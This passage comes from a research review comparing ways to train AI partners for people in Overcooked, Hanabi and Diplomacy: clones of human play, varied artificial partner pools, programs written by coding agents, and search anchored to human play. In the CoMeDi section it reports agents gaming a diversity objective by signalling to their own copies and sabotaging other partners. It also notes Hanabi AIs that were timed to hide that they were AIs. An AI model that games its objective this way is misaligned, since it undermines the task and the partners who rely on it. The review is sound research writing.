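|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

Experiencing more situations therefore removed much of the loss. However, all the partners were software trained in the same way, and people differ from such agents in other ways besides the situations they create.

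Knott and colleagues had tried something similar by starting practice games from moments in human games. They tested the resulting AIs on hand-written cases, such as whether the AI picks up a soup that someone has left on a counter, or takes over when its partner stops moving. Starting from human games improved performance on these tests, but the average score with simulated partners stayed the same or fell. None of the AIs scored above 65% on the tests, including those trained with clones, so practising with a clone had not made an AI very robust.

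Carroll and colleagues had also suggested a more ambitious experiment in which a single agent would train on arbitrary kitchens, so that it would have to learn general ways of coordinating. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues did this in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025), using self-play in a vast number of computer-generated kitchens. With real people, their agent scored higher than population-trained agents, and people rated it above all the other methods tested. It had trained only with a copy of itself and without human records, so this result is roughly what the alternative predicts.

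Beating an ordinary self-play agent is also a modest achievement. In *Controllable Complementarity* (2025), 59 people played with a self-play agent and with another AI trained without human data. The second AI scored higher in every kitchen except Forced Coordination.

Anticipating the partner's behaviour also appears to help in itself. *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an AI that uses a prediction of its partner's behaviour to choose its actions. If a soup is ready and the AI predicts that the person will deliver it, the AI can fetch onions for the next pot. With real people, this AI had a higher average score than a version without the prediction in all five kitchens, although not every difference was significant.

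So both explanations probably have some truth in them, and the 2019 experiments cannot tell how much each contributed.

### Better human models from few games

A clone built from a few games has two main weaknesses. It plays badly in situations missing from its data, and it blends different people's behaviour into one style. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) demonstrated the second weakness with the 2019 games. It compared each player's share of the onions put in pots and of the soups delivered in three kitchens. The clones covered only part of the range found among people. An AI that trains with such a clone may be unprepared for someone who leaves all the deliveries to their partner.

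Knott and colleagues tried to address each weakness. For unfamiliar situations, they hand-wrote a model of a human that behaves sensibly almost anywhere. The model lists the tasks that need doing, picks one and moves towards it, with adjustable settings for things like how far ahead it plans and how often it pauses. An AI trained with this model handled odd situations somewhat better than one trained with a clone, but its average score did not improve.

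To add variety, Knott and colleagues trained an AI with 20 clones instead of one. This improved both its test results and its average score, even though all 20 clones had learned from the same games and differed only in their random starting points. These results come entirely from software partners. They had also tried sessions with real people, but people varied so much that only a huge sample would have revealed the differences between AIs.

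Yang, Carroll and Dragan (2022), in *Optimal Behavior Prior*, observed that people's behaviour is usually closer to expert play than to random play. A clone that starts from a network with random settings must use its scarce human data to learn basic things, such as that soup needs a dish. Yang and colleagues instead trained an agent by self-play in many different kitchens, then used its network as the starting point for behaviour cloning. The network then only has to learn from the human data how people fall short of ideal play. The starting network serves as a statistical *prior*, an assumption held before seeing the data.

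Their problem was harder than Carroll and colleagues' because one clone had to work in kitchens it had never seen, without hand-picked facts to guide it. An ordinary clone trained for this never delivered a soup when paired with itself. A clone that started from the expert network scored much closer to the person it was imitating.

The two clones scored about equally well on cross-entropy, the usual measure of prediction. The ordinary clone scored 1.60 and the one with the expert start scored 1.70, or 1.61 if only its last layer was trained on the data. About half the recorded actions were "wait", and the ordinary clone reduced its average error by giving waiting too much probability, which made it useless at cooking.

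The AIs that trained with the improved clones scored highest in almost all of the five test kitchens, though sometimes by slim margins. The AI that trained with the ordinary clone did worse than a self-play agent, the reverse of the 2019 result. Yang and colleagues concluded that, in Overcooked, assuming that a partner plays perfectly works better than using a bad human model.

No real people took part in this study. A simulated person produced the human games and also served as the test partner. Yang and colleagues had set it to wait half the time, to match real people, but it otherwise pursued each task efficiently. A prior towards expert play suits such a partner. Two other simulated people, who also made errors in choosing goals and moves, gave similar results in preliminary experiments. But real people may have habits that no expert would share, and the study can't show how well the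 method learns those. *Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2025) has since used a simulated person from the same study as its test partner, so the assumptions behind these simulations also affect later results.

Liang and colleagues tested their improved human model with people. The model represents a player's style as a short list of numbers and predicts the player's next action from those numbers and the game so far. Changing the numbers creates a new partner, so the AI can practise with a different one in every game.

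A few dozen human games were not enough to train this model reliably, so Liang and colleagues first trained it on 100,000 games between artificial agents. They then adjusted it with the human games and chose styles close to those of real players. They tested the resulting AIs in Counter Circuit and in Multi-strategy Counter, a harder version in which the cooks can make onion or tomato soup and a wrong ingredient can ruin the dish. The table shows the AIs' average scores in one-minute games with people.

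| What the AI practised with | Counter Circuit | Multi-strategy Counter |
|---|---|---|
| Plain clone of human games | 53.5 | 85.3 |
| Style model of human games | 59.7 | 77.5 |
| Artificial agents | 76.2 | 64.0 |
| Style model of the artificial agents | 81.1 | 88.3 |
| Style model of the artificial agents, adjusted with human games | 91.1 | 93.1 |

The last two rows differ by 10 points in one kitchen and 5 in the other, which is roughly what the human games contributed once the AI already had varied partners. The 5-point difference could easily be due to chance. The last AI clearly beat the clone-trained one in Counter Circuit, but the difference in Multi-strategy Counter was not significant.

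### Later tests of clone-trained AI with people

The table is also relevant to whether the 2019 result holds up, but Liang and colleagues didn't repeat the original comparison because they left out a self-play agent. They compared the clone-trained AI with stronger methods developed since the 2019 study.

In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021), an AI that had practised with varied artificial partners outperformed one trained with a human clone, although the study's clones had only two-thirds as much data per kitchen as those of Carroll and colleagues. When Liang and colleagues tested the same method, the clone-trained AI did better, scoring about twice as much as the AI trained with varied partners in Counter Circuit and about two and a half times as much in Multi-strategy Counter. The clone-trained AI also beat the best group of artificial agents in Multi-strategy Counter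 but lost to it in Counter Circuit, where Carroll and colleagues' clones had also been poor in 2019.

Its scores do not measure whether people enjoyed playing with it. One participant complained that it "didn't see the onions on the counter that I had placed", and another that it was doing its own thing.

In *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models*, Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues (2025) trained an AI without human records by repeatedly finding artificial partners with which it did badly. Playing with 40 people in the same two kitchens, it scored significantly higher than the clone-trained AI. Some of the p-values, as low as 10⁻¹⁸¹, are far too small for 40 players, which suggests that the analysis treated many measurements from the same person as independent. The ranking may well be right, but the statistics overstate how certain it is.

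This result shows that an AI trained without human records can beat one trained with a simple clone. However, Chaudhary and colleagues did not include the strongest AI from the earlier study, whose style model had been adjusted with human games, so the result does not show that human records are useless. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, a more recent comparison, leaves the same gap, because none of the six kinds of AI that people played with had trained with a clone.

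## Training with varied artificial partners instead of human records

An AI can also prepare to work with people by practising with many different artificial partners. If the partners differ enough, the AI can't rely on any one partner's habits and has to learn to watch its partner and adjust. It can then treat a person as one more unfamiliar partner. This approach needs no recorded human games, which cost money to collect and can raise privacy problems, so it is the main challenge to the claim that an AI needs a model of human behaviour.

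### Fictitious Co-Play

*Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, by researchers at DeepMind, introduced the best-known method of this kind in 2021. They called it *Fictitious Co-Play*.

They first trained 32 agents in self-play. The agents had the same design and differed only in their random starting values. Because each trained separately, they could settle on different conventions, such as which way to step when two cooks meet.

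The researchers then kept three copies of each agent. One came from before training, when the agent acts almost at random, one from the point where it earned half its final score, and one from the end of training. The earlier copies stand in for less skilled players, and they require no extra training because every agent passes through these stages.

Finally, the researchers trained a new agent with all 96 partners, drawing partners at random. If V(a, pᵢ) is the score when the new agent plays policy a with partner pᵢ, training looks for the a that maximises

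(1/96) Σ V(a, pᵢ),

where the sum runs over the 96 partners. The result is a best response to the whole pool. The partners no longer learn, so the new agent has to do all the adapting. It also has a memory of the game so far, which lets it treat a partner who walks clockwise differently from one who walks anticlockwise.

### Results with people

In the main test, 114 people each played 20 one-minute games with a random sequence of AI partners. Besides the Fictitious Co-Play agent, they played with a self-play agent, an agent from a population of 32 that had trained together, and an agent that had practised with a clone, as in the 2019 experiments. All the agents used the same learning algorithm and network design.

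People delivered more soups with the Fictitious Co-Play agent than with any of the others (p < .001 for each). They also preferred it as a partner, though only narrowly over the clone-trained agent (p = .047). The clone-trained agent and the agent from the population scored about equally well with people, who clearly preferred the clone-trained one (p = .003). Practice with a human model may therefore make an AI more pleasant to work with even when it doesn't raise the score.

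The recorded games suggest why Fictitious Co-Play did well. In every kitchen except Forced Coordination, its agent spent more of the game moving than the other agents, probably because it got stuck behind people less often. One participant noticed that some partners "seemed to know they needed to move around me". In kitchens with two pots, the agent used them almost equally, as people do, while the other agents strongly favoured one.

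The method depended heavily on the earlier copies. When the researchers removed them and kept only the fully trained partners, average deliveries in longer games with a human proxy fell from 10.6 soups to 4.7. With a partner that acted at random, they fell from 8.6 to 1.0. The agent also did much worse in tests with people when the earlier copies were removed.

The number of agents mattered less. An AI trained with only four self-play agents and their earlier copies still delivered 8.4 soups with the proxy, and increasing the number of agents from 32 to 128 made almost no difference. So in these kitchens, training with partners of different skill helped more than training with many experts who had different conventions. A half-trained agent hesitates and gets in the way, much as a beginner does, and an AI trained only with experts has never had to deal with that.

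### How strong was the human model?

The clone-trained agent is a weak baseline because the clone it trained with was a poor human model. The researchers recorded five human games per kitchen and used half the data for the training clone and half for the proxy. Each clone therefore learned a kitchen from about 3,000 time steps, or ten minutes of play at the study's speed. The experiment shows that varied artificial partners can be better than a poor human model, but not how they compare with a good one.

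Human records also played a small part in developing Fictitious Co-Play. Its agent never trained with a human model, but the researchers tested agents with software partners, including the human proxy, to decide which ones to try with people. They chose a pool of 32 based on scores with that proxy.

When Liang and colleagues tried Fictitious Co-Play with people, the clone-trained AI beat it easily. They used a pool of eight self-play agents instead of 32. But in the original tests with the proxy, an AI trained with eight agents still delivered 9.1 soups, so pool size alone probably doesn't explain the reversal. The two studies also used different learning algorithms, amounts of human data and some different kitchens. The ranking of the two methods seems to depend on such details.

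### Partners with their own preferences

Every agent in a Fictitious Co-Play pool is trained to maximise the official score, but people don't always try to do that. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* gives an example from a kitchen where the cooks can make onion soup or tomato soup. Tomatoes are further away, so every agent in the pool learned to cook only onion soup. If a person who dislikes onions starts a tomato soup, the Fictitious Co-Play agent adds an onion, which makes the soup worthless.

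The proposed remedy gives each training partner a hidden reward of its own. This reward is a weighted sum of events in the game,

w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … ,

where each φ records whether a certain event has happened, such as picking up a tomato or delivering a soup, and each weight w says how much the partner likes or dislikes it. The algorithm draws the weights at random and trains each partner alongside an agent that pursues the official score. It then discards partners that behave too much alike and trains the final AI with the rest. In games with people, this AI scored higher than those trained without biased partners, and people rated it the most helpful.

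The paper also proves that for any fixed way of playing, some hidden reward makes it optimal. This offers limited reassurance, because a reward of zero for everything makes every way of playing optimal. In practice, the pool covers only preferences about events that the researchers thought to include. Their choice of events draws on what they know about people, so the method uses some human knowledge even without human records.

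### Partners with different conventions

Separate training runs can also produce similar conventions. One way to prevent this is to reward agents for acting differently from one another, but agents can act differently while following the same convention. For example, two cooks may walk different routes to the same pot and still work together perfectly.

Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023), in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, use cross-play to tell whether a difference matters. If c is a new convention and D is the set of conventions found so far, their method, CoMeDi, looks for a c that makes

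V(c, c) − max V(c, d)

large, where the maximum runs over every d in D. The new convention must score well with itself and badly with even the most compatible of the earlier ones.

Agents can satisfy this formula by cheating. For example, an agent might learn to put a plate in an odd place at the start of the game. A copy of the agent picks the plate up, and the two cooperate. A partner that leaves the plate alone isn't a copy, so the agent sabotages the game. This produces a low cross-play score even if the two agents cook in exactly the same way. An AI that practised with such saboteurs would learn little about people.

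To stop this, Sarkar and colleagues begin some practice games with a mixture of moves from play with a copy and play with a stranger. At a random, unannounced moment, the game switches to play with a copy, and from then on the agent earns points only by cooperating. The agent can no longer tell from the opening whether sabotage will be rewarded, so it learns to play in good faith. When playing Overcooked with people, an AI that had learned from the resulting conventions scored higher than a self-play agent and one trained with partners that merely acted differently, and it also outscored pairs of people.

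How well the method works still depends on the kitchen. In Multi-strategy Counter, Liang and colleagues found that the method's agents never learned to use tomatoes. The AI trained with those agents averaged 27 points when playing with people, compared with 85 for the clone-trained AI.

*Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* shows that a pool of training partners can miss many conventions. In one of its games, four agents start in the middle of a grid and must each go to a different goal. There are four goals, so they can be assigned in 24 ways. Self-play agents scored 990 with copies of themselves but 77 with agents from other training runs, and Fictitious Co-Play raised the second score only to 236.

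The paper's own method reached 957. It penalises partners for getting close to randomly chosen situations, so they have to find another way to do the task. For instance, a partner that must avoid one corridor learns to walk around it. The algorithm gradually stops penalising essential steps such as picking up a plate, since a partner that can't do those is little use for practice. In Overcooked, the resulting AI had the highest score in all five kitchens, both with proxies and with 40 people. However, the researchers tuned their method separately for each environment, which may account for part of its lead. None of the AIs it was compared with had trained with a clone.

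### Generating new partners

Any pool contains a limited number of partners. GAMMA, the style model of Liang and colleagues, learns from the pool to generate new ones. One network summarises a player's style in 16 numbers, and a second uses them to predict the player's actions. Training also keeps the summaries close to a standard bell-shaped distribution, so the program can create a new partner by drawing 16 numbers from that distribution. Numbers between those of two known players tend to produce a style between theirs.

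Liang and colleagues tried this with three pools of agents: one from Fictitious Co-Play, one from CoMeDi, and one from a method that rewards agents for behaving differently from one another. The table shows average scores in one-minute games with people.

| Pool | Counter Circuit: pool itself | Counter Circuit: with GAMMA | Multi-strategy Counter: pool itself | Multi-strategy Counter: with GAMMA |
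|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious Co-Play | 26.2 | 57.9 | 34.4 | 65.4 |
| CoMeDi | 56.9 | 72.2 | 27.1 | 34.7 |
| Reward for varied behaviour | 76.2 | 81.1 | 64.0 | 88.3 |

GAMMA improved every score, although the gain from 76.2 to 81.1 was not significant. It could not make up for a pool that lacked an entire strategy, as CoMeDi's low scores in the second kitchen show.

Human records can then help choose among the possible partners. To find styles close to those of real players, Liang and colleagues ran their human games through the first network, averaged the summaries, and drew new partners from near that average. This and some further training on those games raised the best scores in the table by 10 points in Counter Circuit and 5 in Multi-strategy Counter, though the smaller gain may be due to chance.

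Adjusting a model to too few human games can also worsen its performance. In an earlier round of tests with people, Liang and colleagues compared two ways of adjusting the model to human games. Adjusting only the second network gave average scores of 83 in the first kitchen and 104 in the second. Adjusting both networks gave 92 and 34. They had only 11 human games for training in the second kitchen, against 37 in the first, and think the model fitted those 11 too closely. They later reduced the problem by penalising large departures from the original model.

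These results favour combining artificial partners with human game records. Training with artificial partners accounted for most of the performance, and the human records improved it further by showing which of the many possible partners resemble people. This is evidence that a human model helps, at least in one kitchen, but little evidence that one is necessary.

### Varying the kitchen as well

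Most of these agents practise in the same kitchen where they later meet people, but a household robot would have to cope with new people in new homes. Jha and colleagues trained a single self-play agent in a vast number of generated kitchens, but performance was poor when they tried to add varied partners.

*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* combined varied partners with varied kitchens in 2026. The researchers trained several self-play agents, each in a stream of generated kitchens, and saved early, middle and late copies of each, as in Fictitious Co-Play. They then trained a new agent with these partners, again in generated kitchens. This agent also had to predict the next state of the game from what it had seen and its own action. A correct prediction depends partly on what the partner does, so the agent had to learn something about its partner's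 behaviour.

Training with varied partners clearly helped in a simple foraging game in which two agents must meet at one of two goals. With an unfamiliar partner and new goal positions, an agent trained with Jha and colleagues' method earned about half as much as one trained with varied partners. Varying the environment had not been enough to prevent private conventions.

In the Overcooked study, the new agent scored highest with people in both kitchens. People also rated it more adaptable and less frustrating than the five other agents. It had never trained in either kitchen, while four of the others had trained specifically for those kitchens.

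The agent predicted human partners' movements better than chance, although it had not trained on any human games. The paper shows the accuracy only in a graph. Beating chance is also fairly easy, because people spend much of an Overcooked game standing still. The predictions were more accurate for people who scored well, so skilled players seem easier to predict. When the researchers removed the prediction task from training, cross-play scores with other agents fell.

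The agent also seems to estimate its partner's skill. Its internal activity showed whether a software partner was a copy saved early, midway or late in training, and the difference became clearer as the game went on. The same measurements loosely correlated with how much Overcooked experience people said they had.

Such an estimate can change what the agent does. In one example, the agent is holding an onion, the nearest pot contains one onion, and a pot further away contains two. With a well-trained software partner, the agent tends to use the nearest pot, which will still need a third onion, but with a poorly trained partner it tends to walk to the other pot and complete a soup by itself.

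This result partly reconciles the two sides. Predicting the partner appears to help, as supporters of human models would expect, but the agent learned to do so from artificial partners. The researchers add that its predictions capture broad skill more than a particular person's intentions, and detailed human records might help it infer those intentions.

### Programs written by coding agents

In late November 2026, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues presented a very different approach in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*. They had coding agents, which are language models with tools for editing files and running code, write the AI partner as an ordinary computer program. Each agent received the rules of a game and had up to two hours to write a program that would play well with programs written independently by others. It could test its drafts only by having them play with copies of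 themselves. The finished program played without further help from the language model.

The researchers ran each coding agent six times, with differently worded instructions, and paired the resulting programs. They used the six kitchens of OvercookedV2, which are harder than the original ones because the cooks see only part of the kitchen and may not know which soup to make. The cooks lose 20 points for delivering the wrong soup. In some kitchens, a cook can learn the recipe by pressing a button or watching which ingredients the partner uses. In the two "test-time" kitchens, the cooks must work out what each other's signals mean during the game. The table shows average cross-play scores, all from software partners.

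| Kitchen | Fictitious Co-Play | GAMMA | Best of six earlier methods | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demo Cook Simple | 1 | 4 | 112 | 191 | 196 |
| Demo Cook Wide | 13 | 4 | 62 | 211 | 203 |
| Grounded Coordination Simple | 46 | 7 | 46 | 137 | 134 |
| Grounded Coordination Ring | 6 | 17 | 83 | 150 | 130 |
| Test-time Simple | 6 | 7 | 7 | 155 | 172 |
| Test-time Wide | 23 | 10 | 23 | 177 | 218 |

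The coding agents won in all six kitchens, usually by a wide margin. Difficulty coordinating with strangers only partly explains the low scores of Fictitious Co-Play and GAMMA. GAMMA's agents scored only 4 to 24 points even when paired with copies of themselves, so they had barely learned to play in these kitchens.

Repeated testing was important to the coding agents' success. In all 30 combinations of model and game setting, the final program had higher cross-play scores than the first draft. Claude Fable 5.1 also wrote alternative partners to check whether its program could cope with them, a small version of the varied pool in Fictitious Co-Play. Weaker language models did much worse, especially in the test-time kitchens.

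### Human conventions in words

Chirra and colleagues also used Hanabi to test whether a coding agent can follow human conventions from a written description. The test partners were the Will-Hanabi bot, which members of the Hanabi community developed to play by a published set of conventions, and proxies that Dizdarević and colleagues had built from human games. Some coding agents received the beginners' level of the published conventions as text, with worked examples, and others received only the rules of the game.

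| Player | With own copy | With other training runs | With proxies | With the convention-following bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-Belief Learning, an earlier method that discourages arbitrary conventions | 24.1 | 23.8 | 19.7 | 5.2 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, rules only | 20.6 | 19.5 | 19.3 | 14.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, with written conventions | 21.8 | 20.8 | 18.2 | 20.3 |
| Hybrid based on Claude Fable 5.1 | 24.3 | 24.0 | 21.0 | 21.7 |
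| Hybrid based on GPT-6 Astra | 24.3 | 24.1 | 21.8 | 22.0 |

With the written conventions, Claude Fable 5.1's programs averaged 20.25 with the bot, up from 14.87 and close to the 21.05 that the bot scores with a copy of itself. Their average with the proxies fell slightly. Knowing a convention is useful mainly when the partner follows it, and the proxies imitate players who may not all follow this one closely.

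The programs still scored lower with their own copies than neural networks do, perhaps because it is hard to write explicit rules for everything a long series of hints implies. The hybrids address this by training a neural network in self-play with an additional penalty,

L = L_self-play + 0.2 · L_imitation,

where L_imitation is the cross-entropy between the network's choices and the moves that the written program would make. The program steers the network towards human conventions, and self-play teaches it to use them well. The hybrids had the best scores with both kinds of test partner, and even did better with the bot than the bot does with itself.

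Written conventions may be especially useful for rare moves, which they can explain in a few sentences. In a *finesse*, a player hints at a card that can't be played yet, and the next player infers that they hold the missing card and plays it unseen. In three-player games, the chance to do this came up on fewer than one turn in 200. GPT-6 Astra's programs attempted a finesse in 0.35% of these cases when they had only the rules, and in 43% when they had the conventions. A clone would need a great many recorded games to get many examples of such a move, and an earlier experiment found that a Hanabi clone lost this sort of rare convention.

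### Is a language model free of human data?

The agents in a Fictitious Co-Play pool start with random parameters and learn only from playing the game. A language model, however, has learned from an enormous amount of human writing, which may include strategy guides, discussions of these games and research papers about them. The programs it writes are therefore only partly independent of human data.

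Chirra and colleagues tested how much the models had memorised about the kitchens. GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the six OvercookedV2 kitchens, yet its programs beat every earlier method in them. The Claude models named all six, but no model could reproduce a floor plan exactly. Coding agents also did well in two new kitchens that the researchers designed. Memorised solutions are therefore unlikely to explain most of the result in Overcooked.

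In Hanabi, by contrast, the models earned 83–89% of the available points when asked about the beginners' conventions from memory, though they did worse at applying them to examples. This knowledge may explain why, even without the written conventions, Claude Fable 5.1's programs scored nearly three times as much with the bot as Off-Belief Learning did.

Whether this counts against the original claim depends on what "human model" means. McIlroy-Young and colleagues proposed modelling individual human decisions. The coding agents had no such model, but they had something closer to the general knowledge that lets two friends choose the same meeting place in New York. If their programs turn out to work well with people, detailed records of human play will look less necessary, though knowledge about people will look as necessary as before.

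No people have yet played with these programs, and high cross-play scores could be misleading. Language models learn from much of the same text, so their programs may agree with one another more than they would with a person. There is a hint of this in the Hanabi results, where Claude Fable 5.1's programs, without the written conventions, averaged 19.5 points with one another and 14.9 with the bot that plays by human conventions.

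## Keeping an AI's play close to human play

A human model can also guide the AI's own behaviour. People read meaning into what a partner does, so an AI that gives a Hanabi hint for a reason no person would guess may cause its partner to play the wrong card. The hybrids of Chirra and colleagues reduced this risk with a penalty for departing from a program that followed human conventions. Most other work uses *regularisation towards human play*, which penalises the AI during training or search for straying from a cloned human policy.

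### The anchored rule

Let π(a) be the probability that the clone takes action a, and let Q(a) be the AI's estimate of that action's value, such as the final score it expects. The AI then takes action a with probability

P(a) ∝ π(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ),

where ∝ means that the results are scaled to add up to 1. The number λ sets the pull towards human play. When λ is very large, the AI copies the clone, and as λ approaches zero, it simply takes the action with the highest value.

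Suppose that people choose the first of two actions 70% of the time and the second 30%, while the AI values them at 10 and 11 points. With λ = 10, the AI chooses the second action 32% of the time, about as often as people do. This rises to 54% with λ = 1 and 98% with λ = 0.2. The AI favours the second action when it is worth more than the first by over λ · ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85λ points. The AI will therefore depart from the common human choice to avoid a disaster, but usually not to gain a fraction of a point.

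If the clone gave every action the same probability, this rule would be the noisy-choice model with β = 1/λ. The anchor lets the rule represent conventions, which the noisy-choice model can't do. If keeping left and keeping right are equally safe but people nearly always keep left, the AI will nearly always keep left too.

The rule also has a precise justification. It gives the probabilities that maximise

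Σ P(a) · Q(a) − λ · Σ P(a) · log(P(a)/π(a)).

The first sum is the average value of the AI's choices. The second is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which is zero when the AI acts exactly like the clone and grows as the AI favours actions that people rarely take. λ is the number of points subtracted for each unit of divergence. A suitable λ depends on how the game is scored, and is much larger in Hanabi, where the maximum score is 25, than in a game where values run from 0 to 1.

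### Stronger play that still predicts people

In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) found that an AI can use search to play better than a clone trained to imitate people, and still predict human moves at least as well.

Plain tree search made Maia's predictions worse, which seems to contradict this result, but that search had probably strayed too far from human play. It used the settings of a standard chess engine, whereas Jacob and colleagues varied how strongly the search favoured the moves Maia expected. When the search favoured those moves only weakly, the accuracy of the Maia network for 1100-rated players fell from 51.1% to 47.4%. When it favoured them more strongly, accuracy rose slightly, to 51.3%.

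The gain was larger for better players, perhaps because they plan further ahead and a search imitates some of that planning. Accuracy rose from 53.2% to 54.3% for players rated 1900. In the board game Go, it rose from 57.8% to 58.5% for professionals. With some settings that improved prediction, the network with search also won more than 90% of games against the same network without it. The added strength helps because clones often play worse than the strong players they copy. The Maia network for 1900-rated players, for example, plays hundreds of rating points below them.

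In Hanabi, Jacob and colleagues trained a clone on about 236,000 human games and added search with different values of λ. The table shows how often each version predicted a person's move and how many points it scored when playing with a copy of itself.

| Version | Prediction accuracy | Score with own copy |
|---|---|---|
| Search with no pull (λ = 0) | 25.3% | 20.0 |
| Search with λ = 0.5 | 56.0% | 23.7 |
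| Search with λ = 1 | 60.2% | 23.4 |
| Search with λ = 2 | 62.4% | 22.9 |
| Clone without search | 63.6% | 19.7 |

With λ = 10, the search predicted people about as well as the clone did and still scored 22.0. It mainly avoided blunders, such as plays that lose the last life, while following human hint conventions.

The low score without any pull shows that the anchor also helps players predict each other. Each player's search assumed that the other would play like the clone, which was nearly true when both stayed near the clone but false when both searched freely. A human partner also has expectations about the AI, which are more likely to be correct if it behaves roughly as people do. However, all these games were between programs, so they show strength and resemblance to people, but only suggest that the method would help with collaboration.

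### Three steps in Hanabi

In *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022) adapted this technique to build a partner. They wanted to improve on the plain best response to a clone, which Carroll and colleagues had used in Overcooked. Their clone learned from about 235,000 two-player games on the website Board Game Arena, in which people averaged 15.9 points.

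The first step produces a human model with several skill levels. A single clone would blend these levels, so an AI that trains with it may be unprepared for a good partner. Hu and colleagues generated 250,000 games between players that used anchored search, with each player's λ drawn at random from around 1, 2, 5 or 10. They then trained a new network to imitate these players, with each player's approximate λ as an input. Lowering that input makes the network play better, much as raising the rating does in Maia-2.

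In self-play, this network scored 21.8 points at its weakest level and 22.7 at its strongest, compared with 19.7 for the original clone. Even the weakest level scored well above the human average in the data, so the network probably represents good players better than it does beginners.

The second step trains a best response to this network, but with a pull towards human play. In each situation, the AI takes the action with the highest

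Q(a) + λ · log π(a),

which is also the likeliest action under the anchored rule. With the λ of 0.1 used here, an action that is ten times as common among people gets a bonus of about 0.23 points. This is enough to settle near-ties in favour of the human choice. Without the bonus, the AI might learn a strange move that happens to make the partner network play slightly better, but that would only confuse a person.

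The third step adds search during the game, to cope with people who do things the training partner never did. Before each move, the AI guesses which cards it might be holding and simulates 5,000 continuations. It then applies the anchored rule again, this time with the policy from the second step as the anchor. The pull toward that policy is strong (λ = 2), so the search changes the planned move mainly when another looks much better.

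The technique requires a lot of computation for a card game. Generating the games for the first step took 42 hours on 500 graphics processors. Dizdarević and colleagues later used the technique to build their Hanabi proxies.

### Hanabi with people

Hu and colleagues tested the method in two experiments with people. For the first, they recruited 56 players of varied skill through Reddit, the Board Game Arena forum, Twitter, Facebook advertisements and two Discord channels for Hanabi enthusiasts. Players who finished received a gift card worth $40 or $80. Each participant played one game with the new AI, one with a plain best response to the clone and one with a human expert, in random order.

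The experts came from a well-known Hanabi group and had each played for more than 500 hours. Everyone had a random username and nobody could chat. The AIs also paused before moving, and paused longer when the choice was harder, so that their speed would not reveal that they were AIs. A team that lost all three lives scored zero. The table shows the average scores, grouped by the players' own ratings of their skill.

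| Players | With human experts | With plain best response | With three-step AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (56) | 14.5 | 16.7 | 17.2 |
| Newcomers (2) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 |
| Beginners (17) | 9.1 | 14.8 | 14.5 |
| Intermediate (23) | 14.6 | 19.5 | 18.5 |
| Experts (14) | 23.1 | 16.9 | 19.3 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that their AI was a better partner for strangers than human experts were. Its average was 2.6 points higher, but the standard errors of the two averages were 1.3 and 1.5 points, so the difference could be due to chance. The difference between the two AIs was not significant either.

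Experts did much better with other experts than with either AI, probably because they knew the same conventions. But experts were poor partners for beginners, who may not have understood their hints. The AIs had learned from the website's broad mix of players, which includes few of these experts. A human model therefore helps most when the AI's partners are like the people the model was built from.

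The second experiment compared the two AIs more closely. Expert players alternated between them for up to 20 games. They knew which AI they were playing with and earned $0.60 for each point.

| AI partner | Games | Average score | Perfect games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain best response to the clone | 111 | 21.2 | 22.5% |
| Three-step AI | 113 | 22.2 | 31.9% |

Both differences favour the new method, but neither is significant at the usual 5% level (p = .097 for the score and p = .058 for perfect games). Gaining one point at this level of play is harder than it looks because few points remain to be won. Hu and colleagues did not have the budget to test the steps separately, so nobody knows which ones helped.

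These experiments test collaboration directly, because the people and the AI shared one score. They suggest that anchoring adds a little to what an AI gains from practising with a good clone. The plain best response already did well, perhaps because its clone was trained on hundreds of thousands of games, rather than the dozen or so per kitchen available in Overcooked. Anchoring also needs this much data, which is its main limitation.

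### Diplomacy without messages

In the board game *Diplomacy*, an AI must find allies who are also its rivals. Seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and a player who controls 18 wins. Players write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time. A unit can support another player's attack, and it is almost impossible to win without such help. In the "no-press" version, players may not talk, so they have to propose alliances through their moves.

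Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, built an agent called Diplodocus. It treats every player as trying to do well while staying close to the choices of a model trained to imitate human play, and it assumes that players differ in how strong this pull towards human play is. On each turn, it uses these assumptions to predict the other players' orders. It then chooses its own orders with a very weak pull, so its play can depart further from human habits than the play it predicts for others. On the first turn it uses a stronger pull, which produces more human-like openings.

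The agent learns by self-play under the same assumptions. Without an anchor, self-play agents predicted human moves less and less accurately as training went on, even when they started as clones.

The tournament had 200 games and 62 human players, with one agent and six people in each game. The players knew that an AI was present but not which player it was. They were paid by the hour instead of competing for prizes, which discouraged cheating. A player's score depended on how many supply centres they held at the end, and seven equal players would average 14.3%. Each agent played 50 games. The table ranks agents among the 43 participants, human or AI, who played at least five games.

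| Agent | Use of human records | Average score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Anchor, with a stronger pull in training | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | Anchor, with a weaker pull in training | 26% | 3 |
| BRBot | Clone as training partner | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | None | 13% | 32 |

The standard errors are 3 to 4 percentage points. The agent trained without human records was clearly worse than the others, although its method had reached superhuman strength in a two-player version of the game. As Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge, the tournament did not clearly show whether Diplodocus was better than BRBot, the best response to a clone.

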